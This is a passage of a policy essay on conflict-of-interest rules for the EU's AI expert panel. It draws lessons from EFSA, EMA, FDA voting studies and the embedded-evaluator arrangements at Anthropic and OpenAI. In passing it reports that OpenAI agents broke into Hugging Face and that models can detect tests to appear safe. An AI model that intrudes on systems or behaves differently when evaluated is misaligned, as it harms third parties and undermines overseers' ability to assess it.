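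Three of the researchers were still dissatisfied in the autumn. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) lists the panel's "structural opacity" among four objections to its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Their July article included the kind of disclosure they wanted from the panel. They reported in a few lines that Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, that their laboratory had grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, and that the website that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can then decide whether these ties matter.

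### Cooling-off periods in food safety

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which has outside scientists assess pesticides, additives and other products, goes well beyond requiring disclosure. It bars anyone with a current job or investment in an affected industry from its scientific panels (EFSA, 2025). Investments stop counting as soon as the expert sells them, and funds whose holdings the expert cannot influence do not count at all.

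Other private work on a panel's subject, including consultancy and seats on company advisory boards, disqualifies an expert until two years after it ends. A former industry employee can join after those two years but can't become chair or vice-chair until five years after leaving.

Applied to AI, EFSA's two-year rule would have barred one of the EU panel's first appointees until October 2026. Miles Brundage, one of the panel's two American members, left OpenAI in October 2024, about 19 months before joining. But Brundage said that wanting more independence was one reason for leaving, and someone who has recently worked on policy inside a leading company knows things that few professors do.

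Two years is also a long time in AI. An engineer who last worked for a provider two years ago may never have seen the methods it uses now. The rule reduces the risk of loyalty to a former employer, but by the time a person can join, much of their inside knowledge is out of date. The same delay matters much less for food additives, which change slowly. It would suit AI better to require a shorter wait for general membership, and the full two years only before a former employee could lead work on the old employer's models.

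EFSA disqualifies an expert if more than 25% of the funding for their research on the panel's subject over the past two years came from private sources. The calculation includes money that benefits the expert through their institution, which Article 10 of the AI regulation would not cover. In one of EFSA's examples, a scientist with €200,000 for relevant research has a conflict if companies provided €60,000 of it (30%), but not if they provided €40,000 (20%).

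Computing credits would make this limit hard to apply. Suppose an AI laboratory has €150,000 in public grants and cloud credits with a list price of €60,000. At list price, the credits make up 29% of its support, which is over the limit. If the regulator instead valued them at what the company spent to provide them, and that was half the list price, they would make up 17%, even though the laboratory would be just as dependent.

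EFSA can grant waivers only for its working groups and for meetings that review other assessments. It must first find that the person's expertise is essential, that nobody else suitable has it, and that hearing the person as a witness would not be enough. Someone with a current industry job or investment cannot get a waiver. People who get one may join discussions and help with drafting, but may not lead the work.

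The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) allows witnesses, whom it calls hearing experts, to present information and answer questions, but not to draft, vote or join the panel's own discussion. It publishes their interests but does not screen them. EFSA can therefore learn from industry scientists without giving them a say in the conclusion.

Twice a year, EFSA also checks the accuracy of a random sample of experts' declarations, and it can ask to see an expert's tax return. It can suspend an expert who leaves out a disqualifying interest, or dismiss the expert and ban them from its work for up to ten years. In either case, it must review the scientific work the expert contributed to. The AI Office has a general power to take "appropriate measures", including dismissal, but the regulation does not require random checks or a review of past work.

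### The D&A Pharma judgment

A conflict of interest can also invalidate the regulator's decision. D&A Pharma asked the EMA to approve Hopveus, a drug for alcohol dependence. The Commission refused authorisation, and the company argued that experts consulted by the EMA had ties to the industry.

In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled for a drug company that had been refused a conditional marketing authorisation. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024), the European Medicines Agency had to make sure that its experts had no conflict of interest, and could not require the applicant to prove that an expert was biased. LexisNexis' *CJEU annuls Commission refusal of conditional marketing authorisation* (2024) explains that consulting for a company or leading its clinical trials can compromise an expert's impartiality when the drug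 under review might compete with that company's product. The applicant does not have to show that the tie affected the expert's opinion.

ICCL cited the judgment in its letter to warn that AI companies could get decisions based on the panel's advice overturned. The judgment also weakens Zenner's argument that a group can be impartial even if some members have ties, since the Court was concerned with the ties of individual experts. No court has yet applied the ruling to the AI panel, whose alerts do not bind the AI Office. But the EMA's experts also only gave advice, and the Court still overturned the Commission's decision partly because of their conflicts.

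The EMA interpreted its new duties broadly. Its *Revision of Policy 0044* (2025) sets out what the agency learned from this case and an earlier one. Restrictions should apply to discussions as well as votes, because a conflicted expert can persuade colleagues before leaving the room. Committees and advisory groups should handle interests consistently, and the agency needs a way to deal with interests in research organisations. Revised rules took effect on 1 May 2025, according to the *European Medicines Agency policy on the handling of competing interests* (2024).

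Stricter rules had drawbacks even before the revision. Three days before the judgment, an EMA advisory group on neurology met to discuss lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The agency then annulled the group's advice because of concerns about conflicts of interest, not about the drug itself, and this delayed the approval process, as Citeline's *Leqembi's EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reports.

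The patients' federation EFA (2025) fears that the new rules will exclude patients who have advised companies on what patients need from a treatment, and few others have the experience to replace them. Citeline's *EMA's Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports that the drug industry's European federation also objects, arguing that a strict approach could worsen shortages of specialists. Companies may want friendly experts on a committee, but they also benefit from strict rules when they want a court to annul a decision against them.

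### When public grants count as a conflict

A government can also use conflict-of-interest rules to remove scientists who have no ties to industry. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists who held EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. Pruitt argued that advisers could not be independent of an agency that funded them. The directive exempted state, local and tribal government agencies. It did not bar scientists with industry funding.

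Pruitt had a reasonable point, since a scientist who hopes for another grant may hesitate to criticise the agency that awards it. But the EPA chose most grants through competition and scientific review, and had long managed the remaining risk by keeping advisers away from matters that affected their own grants. The recipients were also among the country's leading experts on pollution.

Federal courts ruled against the directive in 2020. A district court in New York struck down the ban on grant holders because the EPA had not adequately explained why it was abandoning its earlier approach. A federal appeals court in Washington also faulted the agency's reasoning, and the agency gave up the policy. The judges objected to the missing explanation and did not hold that public grants can never create a conflict, so a future administration could try again with better reasons.

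EFSA's position is almost the opposite of Pruitt's. It does not count teaching or research for the public benefit at a public institution, or work experts do for EFSA itself, as a conflict. ICCL likewise saw the Commission's funding of academics as a way to find independent experts. A rule like Pruitt's would have kept many of those academics off the EU panel, leaving more seats for people with private funding.

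### Members who test models for companies

The hardest cases on the EU panel are members from organisations that test models for AI companies. The European Commission's list includes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research; Adam Gleave of FAR.AI; Charlotte Stix, who has led Apollo's work on AI governance; and Hjalmar Wijk, who has been a researcher at METR. Apollo has tested OpenAI's models before release, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo and METR among its embedded assessors, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

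These organisations differ in their financial ties. METR has said it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it computing credits and free access to models. But even an unpaid evaluator depends on companies for access to unreleased models, without which it could not do much of its work.

Article 10 probably does not bar these members, because an agreement between OpenAI and Apollo would not make Apollo's staff parties to it. A provider might argue that this reading is too literal, because the Act requires members to be independent of providers and someone who runs an evaluator depends on its clients. That argument would be strongest against a founder whose organisation earned most of its income from one company.

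EFSA's rules would exclude many more people. They disqualify anyone who works on the panel's subject for a private organisation, even one that takes no money from industry. An organisation counts as public only if it serves the public interest and gets more than half its budget from public bodies. In AI, the rules would probably exclude the staff of most independent evaluators, and Mantas Mazeika, who works for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Nearly all the members would come from universities, although people elsewhere have much of the practical experience of testing the newest models.

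There is still a good case for excluding evaluators from votes on alerts. If Apollo had tested a model and found no serious danger, a member from Apollo who voted for an alert about it would be admitting that colleagues had missed something. For the same reason, EFSA does not let experts take part when a panel reviews their own work. Evaluators may also have promised to keep a company's information confidential, so they could know of a danger and be unable to tell the panel.

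The case for including evaluators is that few other people can judge this kind of evidence. Experienced evaluators know how a model can appear safe because the test was badly designed or because the model detected that it was being tested. Professors who have worked only with published models may never have seen such failures in the latest systems. Evaluators' reputations also depend on finding dangers, which gives evaluators some reason to resist pressure from companies.

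Recusing evaluators only when the panel considers a client's model would not fully solve the problem. Under the reasoning in D&A Pharma, an evaluator who works for OpenAI might also have a conflict over a Google model, because the companies are rivals. The leading providers all compete, so an evaluator with one major client might have to stay out of nearly every alert about an advanced model.

Those recusals would make alerts harder to pass, because each one has the same effect as a vote against. In the earlier example of independent voters, recusing four members would reduce a justified alert's chance of passing from 92.5% to about 80%.

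Evaluators without a seat on the panel could still help it advise on how to test models, and most of that work does not require judging one company's product. When the panel considers an alert, they could present their results and answer questions at a hearing, as EFSA's hearing experts do. But they could not start an alert or vote to obtain a provider's documents, which is a reason to keep evaluators on the panel and change the voting rule instead.

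## Whether financial ties change the advice experts give

Rules on grants, shares and testing contracts are worth the burden only if such ties change what experts advise. The best evidence comes from the FDA's drug committees. The agency publishes transcripts that show how members voted and which financial interests they declared, so researchers can compare the votes of members with and without ties who heard the same evidence and answered the same question.

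### Votes on American drug committees

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined all 221 meetings that the drug committees held from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial interest, most often consulting work or investments. Members were recused in only about 1% of their appearances.

The analysis of votes used much less data. Only 76 meetings produced a clear yes-or-no vote on a specific drug, and 34 of those votes were unanimous. Excluding these and the meetings at which nobody had a tie left 23 to compare. In those 23 meetings, members with a tie to any affected company were 1.10 times as likely to support the drug as members without one. For example, if 60% of members without a tie voted yes, about 66% of members with a tie would have done so. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably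 compatible with the data, was 1.03 to 1.17.

Members with ties to competitors of the drug's sponsor (the company seeking to sell it) were 1.20 times as likely to support the drug, which seems to go against their interests. Ties to the sponsor itself showed no clear effect, but only 11 meetings provided evidence on this, too few to detect any but a very large bias. Lurie and colleagues suggested that the FDA may have screened out the members closest to the sponsor, or that members with ties to any drug company may view the whole industry more favorably.

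*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and found the reverse of the earlier pattern. Members whose only tie was to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so if an untied member had a 50% chance of voting yes, a member tied only to the sponsor would have had a chance of about 60%. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise a 50% chance to 83%. Owning part of the sponsor or being paid to speak for it was also associated with favourable votes, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016).

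The study found no statistically significant difference in voting between members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors and members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the two kinds of tie cancel out or still bias votes. The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8, which includes the odds ratio of 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor.

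Neither study could tell whether money had changed anyone's mind, since a company may invite an expert onto its advisory board because the expert already admires its drug. Pham-Kanter, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, has since tried to separate the two explanations by comparing the same people's votes with and without a tie to the sponsor, so that a member's general attitude to industry cannot explain the difference. The American Economic Association's *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care* (2026) summarises the results from 21 years of meetings. Members with a tie to the sponsor were 15 percentage points more likely to vote in the sponsor's favour than members without any ties, while ties to competitors made no difference.

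Kanter found most of the bias in votes on questions other than approval, such as the safety of drugs already on sale. This may explain why *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, Cooper and Golec's study of approval votes, found little significant evidence that members voted in their financial interests.

Reviews of the wider literature also show an uncertain effect. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (2020) combined four studies of 629 committee reports. Favourable recommendations were 1.20 times as common where financial conflicts existed, but the confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.45, just includes 1, which would mean no effect.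 Adding guidelines, opinion pieces and literature reviews gave a more precise estimate of 1.26, though most of the studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as the drug they discussed.

The link is much stronger for members of the public who speak at the meetings. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying in the drug's favour. Money may not have changed their views, because companies can choose to bring people who already support the drug. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor flew a speaker to a meeting. The EU panel can hold its own hearings, and would be wise to ask every witness, including those from charities and user groups, who pays them and who paid for their trip.

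### Margins and outcomes

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without the members who had ties. The count became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight, but the majority position stayed the same at every meeting.

Three hypothetical committees show when excluding members with financial ties to a drug's sponsor changes only the margin of a vote and when it also changes the outcome. Each committee has 12 members, and the four with ties all vote for the drug.

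| Committee | Untied members' votes (yes–no) | Full vote | Drug's lead before exclusion | Drug's lead after exclusion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable majority | 5–3 | 9–3 | 6 | 2 | Same |
| Close vote | 3–5 | 7–5 | 2 | −2 | Reversed |
| Unanimous | 8–0 | 12–0 | 12 | 8 | Same |

On the first committee, the drug keeps its majority but loses most of its lead. On the second, the four tied members decided the result. On the third, the tied and untied members agreed completely, but removing the four tied members still reduces the drug's lead by four votes, as removing any other four supporters would. Lurie and colleagues included unanimous votes in this part of their analysis, so the count of 31 meetings calls for caution because some of the shifts they found may not reflect bias.

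The finding that excluding members with financial ties never changed the outcome does not hold for every committee. When a committee considered the risks of three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors in 2005, members who had taken consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without ties. Without the members who had ties, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. In a later review of three cancer immunotherapies, one of six results depended on members whom the FDA had allowed to vote despite their conflicts, according to Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial*. In recent work, Kanter also found that a larger share of members with ties to the sponsor makes a favourable majority more likely.

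A change in the margin of a vote can matter even if the majority stays the same. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA departs from its committees' advice more often when the members are divided. If a committee votes 9–3 but its members without financial ties split 5–3, the overall vote may reassure the agency more than the split among those members would justify.

On the EU panel, a few votes could matter more, because an alert needs 31 votes and recused members in effect count against it. Suppose 33 members would support an alert on the evidence alone, but three of them don't vote for it because the company funds their research. The alert fails with 30 votes, and recusing the three would not change that. Replacing them with experts who have no financial ties to the company might allow it to pass.

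### From one drug to every provider

An alert about a particular model is the nearest equivalent in AI to a vote on a drug. The model will usually be in use already, so an alert resembles a vote on the safety of a marketed drug, where Kanter found most of the bias. So for alerts, the drug studies give the EU good reason to worry about members with a close tie to the model's provider, particularly paid advisers and shareholders.

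Much of the panel's other work concerns testing methods and thresholds that affect every provider, and there, having several ties may not be as harmless as it appears to be elsewhere. If a researcher has equal grants from OpenAI and Google, an alert about an OpenAI model would hurt one funder and perhaps help the other, so the two interests might offset each other. But a rule that made both companies pay for months of outside testing would hurt both funders. The two interests would then add up, and the researcher could be under more pressure than a colleague with one grant.

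General rules can also affect providers differently. A high computing threshold exempts smaller developers, and a company that already tests its models thoroughly may welcome a rule that makes its rivals do the same. The effect of a financial tie on an expert's advice would therefore depend on the company, and outsiders might struggle to predict it.

Drug committees start with clinical trial evidence that all the members can read. Scientists advising on how to test a model for deception rely more on judgement and on experience from different laboratories. Their advice is therefore probably more open to influence from financial ties, although nobody has tested this.

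Kanter concludes that the FDA need not ban all industry ties. It could have fewer members with ties to the sponsor and keep those with ties to competitors, who offer similar expertise. EU law may not allow this, since in the D&A Pharma case the Court of Justice treated work for a competitor as a possible conflict of interest. The approach would also be difficult in AI, because so few companies fund the research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) found that 77 computer science professors at four leading universities had direct funding from large technology companies, and that a single company had funded 44 of them. Excluding everyone with a tie to that company from advice about its models would have removed more than half the group.

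### Company money in AI research

The Abdallas examined the funding and work histories of 267 professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 52% had received money directly from at least one of 14 technology companies. The share with any financial link rose to 84% when they also counted support during graduate study and past work, including internships and consultancy. Among professors who had written about AI ethics, 32 of the 33 for whom they had enough information had a link.

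These percentages leave out many people whose CVs gave too little detail. The Abdallas could not determine whether 118 professors had received direct funding, so the true share could be anywhere from 29%, if none had, to 73%, if all had. The four universities are also among the most prestigious in North America, and companies may be less interested in researchers elsewhere.

More recent studies cover far more papers but look less closely at each author. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. About 10% of those published from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding. The annual share rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder, and companies also provide computing power, data and access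 to models.

Papers list company employees as authors more often than they list company grants. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examines papers on language processing, the field from which large language models came. At least one author was from industry on 28% of the papers published since 2000, and on more than a third of those published in 2024.

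Neither study looked for ties that authors had failed to disclose. The most thorough recent evidence on undisclosed ties comes from social media research, where scientists depend on companies for data much as AI researchers depend on companies for access to models. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals for links to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They found that 49% had an author with a tie recent enough to fall under the journal's disclosure rules, but only 20% disclosed any link to industry. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

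Some researchers who don't disclose industry ties may not be trying to hide them. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman and others (2025) found authors who named a company as their funder but declared no competing interests in the same paper. They guessed that many researchers think such ties have no bearing on their work.

The AI Office uses published papers as part of its checks on the declarations of applicants to the EU panel, but a regulator cannot rely on papers for this. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public data, the data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The Office would learn more by asking for full CVs and checking a sample of them with universities.

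The same study helps explain why ICCL and Zenner disagree about the supply of independent experts. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a detectable tie, so a council of 60 chosen from them at random would have about 13 members with one. But authors with six or more of these papers almost always had a tie. Both sides could therefore be right, because the field could have plenty of independent researchers but very few among the best known. The Commission asked applicants to its panel for "proven scientific impact", and a selection based on citations would favour researchers with company funding. The median company-funded paper in Gnewuch and Ruas's data had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers without funding.

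About two thirds of the social media researchers with ties had links to only one of the companies, the kind of exclusive tie that Pham-Kanter linked to biased votes.

### Topics and conclusions

None of these studies tested whether company-funded researchers reach different conclusions from others on the same question. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did find that company ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by the companies' products. The companies may have steered researchers towards safer subjects, or chosen people who already worked on them.

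The tobacco industry is a well-documented precedent. The Abdallas describe how its research council had paid for nearly 2,600 scientific papers by 1986 while spending most of its money on subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. Much of that research was sound. The Abdallas argue that funding can distort a field even when funders do not intend it to, and they do not claim that technology companies have the same intentions as the tobacco industry.

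The only comparable measurement in AI is weak. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers directed 77% of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 72% for papers without outside funding. This slightly narrower range of citations could simply reflect the kinds of problem that companies work on.

If funding mainly affects which subjects scientists study, conflict-of-interest rules will miss much of its influence. A council's members might all be honest, and still none of them might have studied a danger that companies prefer not to fund research on. The regulator would have to look for such gaps when it appoints members, and pay for research to fill them.

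Researchers could also repeat Pham-Kanter's analysis for AI if the EU panel recorded how each member voted and released the votes after a few years. The Commission already publishes the members' declarations of interest. Delaying the release would protect members from immediate pressure. Researchers would need many votes to find a pattern.

### What experts without ties bring

Companies like to hire the best people, so a council that excludes their advisers may have weaker members. Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, found some support for this at the FDA. Advisers with industry ties published more and won more public research grants. Using a statistical model, Kyle and Camara estimated that these advisers were also more skilled and more favourable to drugs, but that removing the ties would have changed the probability of a yes vote only slightly.

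Cooper and Golec studied what happened after Congress effectively excluded committee members with financial conflicts. The committees' average expertise fell sharply, and members became more likely to vote for approval, the opposite of what critics of industry would expect. Less expert members may have been worse at spotting weak evidence. But comparing votes before and after the law cannot rule out other changes, such as better drugs coming before the committees.

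Lurie and colleagues were more optimistic about finding experts without financial ties. Seven of the 16 committees they studied kept the share of members with conflicts at or below 20%, and they took this as a sign that the others could too, with enough effort. Such experts may be harder to find in AI, because few people outside the companies have worked with the newest models.

An expert's knowledge is less useful if the expert is reluctant to act on it. Suppose an expert with company ties would recognise a dangerous model 75% of the time on knowledge alone, and an expert without ties 60% of the time. A bias as large as the 15 points that Kanter measured would cancel that advantage when the model belonged to the expert's own funder, but not when it belonged to another company. This favours recusing experts from cases that involve their funders over banning anyone with a tie, provided that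 the voting rule does not count a recused member's absence against an alert.

Experts without financial ties can also have strong views. Cooper and Golec found that links to advocacy groups helped predict how members voted. Cochrane's review includes a study of 12 breast cancer guidelines, which found that those with radiologists among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening. With so few guidelines, the difference could be due to chance, but specialists plausibly favour the procedure they perform. A scientist who has spent ten years warning that AI could escape human control, or dismissing the idea, would also find it hard to change their mind.

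But experts who take a company's money can also have strong opinions, so this is a reason to choose members who disagree with one another rather than to prefer those with ties. Discussion among them can then improve the result. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* estimates from transcripts of FDA meetings that deliberation significantly increases the accuracy of committees' decisions.

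## How regulators can get the knowledge that companies hold

Experts without ties to AI companies still need evidence to judge, and the companies hold most of it. A regulator has to learn from the companies without letting them steer its conclusions.

### The case for industry expertise

Companies build nearly all the leading models. Stanford University's AI Index found that almost 90% of the notable models released in 2024 came from industry, up from 60% a year earlier. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Researchers also moved to companies, which had the computing power. About 21% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2004, and almost 70% did in 2020.

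Even an excellent academic scientist may have no experience of training a model at OpenAI's scale, where some failures first appear. Providers also keep the training records, which an engineer can use to work out when a worrying behaviour started and what colleagues changed in response. They use new models internally before releasing them, so their staff meet problems that outsiders have not had a chance to see. If a model does something dangerous during that time, only the provider has the full logs.

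Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a model's final checkpoint, the last saved copy before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst damage could come from a model its developer is still using privately. Safety also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model, and an evaluator cannot check those by questioning the model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

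A council that ignored what companies know could miss a danger that company engineers had already noticed, or recommend a safeguard that they had tried and found useless. This is a strong reason to hear from companies but a much weaker one to let them vote, since an engineer can explain a log without helping to decide how the regulator should respond.

### Records and people

A company's files and systems contain only part of what its employees know. The evaluator METR says that when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. What employees know can be central to a risk assessment. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that a key conclusion about risk in Anthropic's February 2026 report rested mainly on a survey of 16 members of staff.

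A regulator can copy records, compare them with one another and return to them years later, but only if it knows they exist. Employees know things that an order to produce documents will not reveal, such as which tests their colleagues distrust, which alarms everyone has learned to ignore, and which experiments failed so badly that nobody wrote them up. But memory is less reliable than a log, and employees may be careful about what they say when their manager is in the room.

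### Seats on the council

Giving a company employee a voting seat is the simplest way to bring in what employees know, because that person can correct a technical mistake as soon as someone makes it. But the employee would also vote on matters that affect their employer and hear what the council thinks of rival companies. Recusal would not help much in AI, where a handful of large providers have an interest in almost everything the council does. A seat for a smaller company would create fewer conflicts but bring in less knowledge of the largest models.

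The FDA's drug committees get industry knowledge from non-voting representatives. A 1997 law requires each committee to include one, from a company that the matter under review does not directly affect. Under the agency's rules, these representatives may vote only on procedure and normally may not see other companies' trade secrets. They speak for the industry as a whole and must show restraint in doing so.

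A representative without a vote can still influence how others vote, which is why the EMA restricts discussion as well as voting. A representative might rightly point out that a factory cannot make a drug the way the committee wants, but might also use the same authority to make an inconvenient safety measure sound impossible. The committee might have nobody who could tell whether the claim was true.

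In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would limit the appointment of company employees to its advisory committees wherever the law allowed, and give more places to patients and caregivers. Companies could still attend meetings and present their views like anyone else. The 1997 law requires an industry representative on drug panels, so the policy could change those panels the least. Industry representatives had never voted, so the policy also could not directly change the outcome of votes.

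The drug industry has hundreds of companies, so the FDA can usually find a representative whose employer has no direct stake in the product. An AI council would struggle to do this, because the few leading providers all compete with one another.

### A separate forum

The EU put industry in a different body, the Advisory Forum. Its 174 members, including some from small companies and start-ups, serve for two years, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). The AI Act requires the membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The Forum can write opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and must publish an annual report on its activities.

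Applications closed in September 2025, but by April 2026 the Commission had still not announced the members. That month, 30 organisations and five individual researchers and advocates protested in a letter to the head of the AI Office, published as Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The signatories, who included Amnesty International and the European consumers' organisation BEUC but no AI companies, called the Forum the Act's only formal way of bringing different interests together. Without it, they wrote, the AI Office and the AI Board were settling many questions between themselves, and anyone who wanted to influence those decisions needed contacts and experience in Brussels.

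Large companies have those contacts, so the delay probably hurt them less than it hurt a disability-rights group. They can also gain influence through individual appointments. Four days after the Commission named the Forum's members, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reported criticism of the Commission for making Siemens chair Jim Hagemann Snabe an envoy on industrial AI. Siemens had recently lobbied to weaken the AI Act.

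The Forum held its first meeting on 19 June and its second on 16 November, which is as often as the Act requires. At the November meeting, members elected two co-chairs, one for non-commercial views and one for commercial views (European Commission, *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*). They then split into groups to discuss either AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) or AI agents. The AI Office also presented other subjects on which it wanted advice.

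The commercial co-chair is the chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-powered analytics to businesses. Someone in that position can explain what happens to a smaller firm when a rule is vague or a model provider will not share its documentation, but is less likely to know what went wrong in a training run at a company such as OpenAI.

Even an OpenAI engineer would have reason to keep quiet about this in front of 173 other people, some of them from competitors. A meeting would also last 14 and a half hours if every member spoke for five minutes. The Forum is therefore better at collecting objections to a proposal than at finding out how a model works. Companies can also sway the Forum by supplying most of the technical detail, since they can afford to send specialists and many charities cannot. The signatories of the April letter said uncertain funding made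 it hard for civil-society groups and academics to plan for this work.

### Public hearings

At a hearing, a company has to make its claims where competitors, critics and journalists can check them. The record may later show that the company has changed its position, whereas a regulator that heard only one statement might misjudge what the industry wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

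Hearings reveal a company's positions better than technical facts. The company chooses its witness, often an executive who can truthfully claim not to know the answer. Lawyers help prepare the statement, and trade secrets give the witness a good reason to refuse the most interesting questions. A council can learn more from a hearing by sending its questions in advance and asking for an engineer who worked on the matter. It could then hold a closed session for the confidential part and publish a summary.

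### Compelled documents

The AI Office can legally demand records that a company would not volunteer, and the risk of a fine discourages the company from leaving anything out.

The Office still depends on the company to interpret the records. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's published account of its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a task, an evaluator cannot tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model was capable but unwilling.

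Counting refusals as successes was a cautious choice, because it makes the model look more capable of harm. A company that counted them as failures could report a lower score from the same answers. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. It would score 70% under OpenAI's method, but 30% if refusals counted as failures. An official who received only the final figure would not know that the company had chosen how to count refusals.

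Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points in development where such choices arise, and to make providers explain what they chose at each one. Providers would still be free to choose, but the Office could compare their choices. The list would need regular updates, because new training methods could bring choices that aren't on it.

### Former employees

Regulators can also hire people who know what to ask companies for. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, who led work on model alignment at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. A former employee can explain that a reassuring document is a summary of a much longer one, or that engineers record the real reasons for a decision elsewhere.

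People a regulator hires from companies may have old contracts that stop them from revealing particular secrets, though not from using general skills. They may also keep a former employer's assumptions about which dangers are realistic. Officials also leave for companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. An official who hopes to make a similar move has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

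Current employees have more recent knowledge, but they have more to lose by talking. The AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. It could learn from a single report which document to demand. An anonymous informant may be mistaken or have a grudge, so the Office would need to check the claim against records.

### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors can read a company's records and talk to its staff over weeks or months. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit such assessors, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI.

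Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It says Anthropic cannot publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are meant to examine that evidence on the public's behalf. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's published conclusions.

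A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms differ, as the table shows for three of the arrangements. Details of the last two come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

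| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | About eleven weeks for the first published assessment | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal tools and data, interviews with staff | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests |
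| What the company can keep out of the report | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |

Transluce's terms are the narrowest. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its staff can read the models' unedited reasoning, which OpenAI does not normally show to outsiders. But Transluce says it does not have anything comparable to employee-like access.

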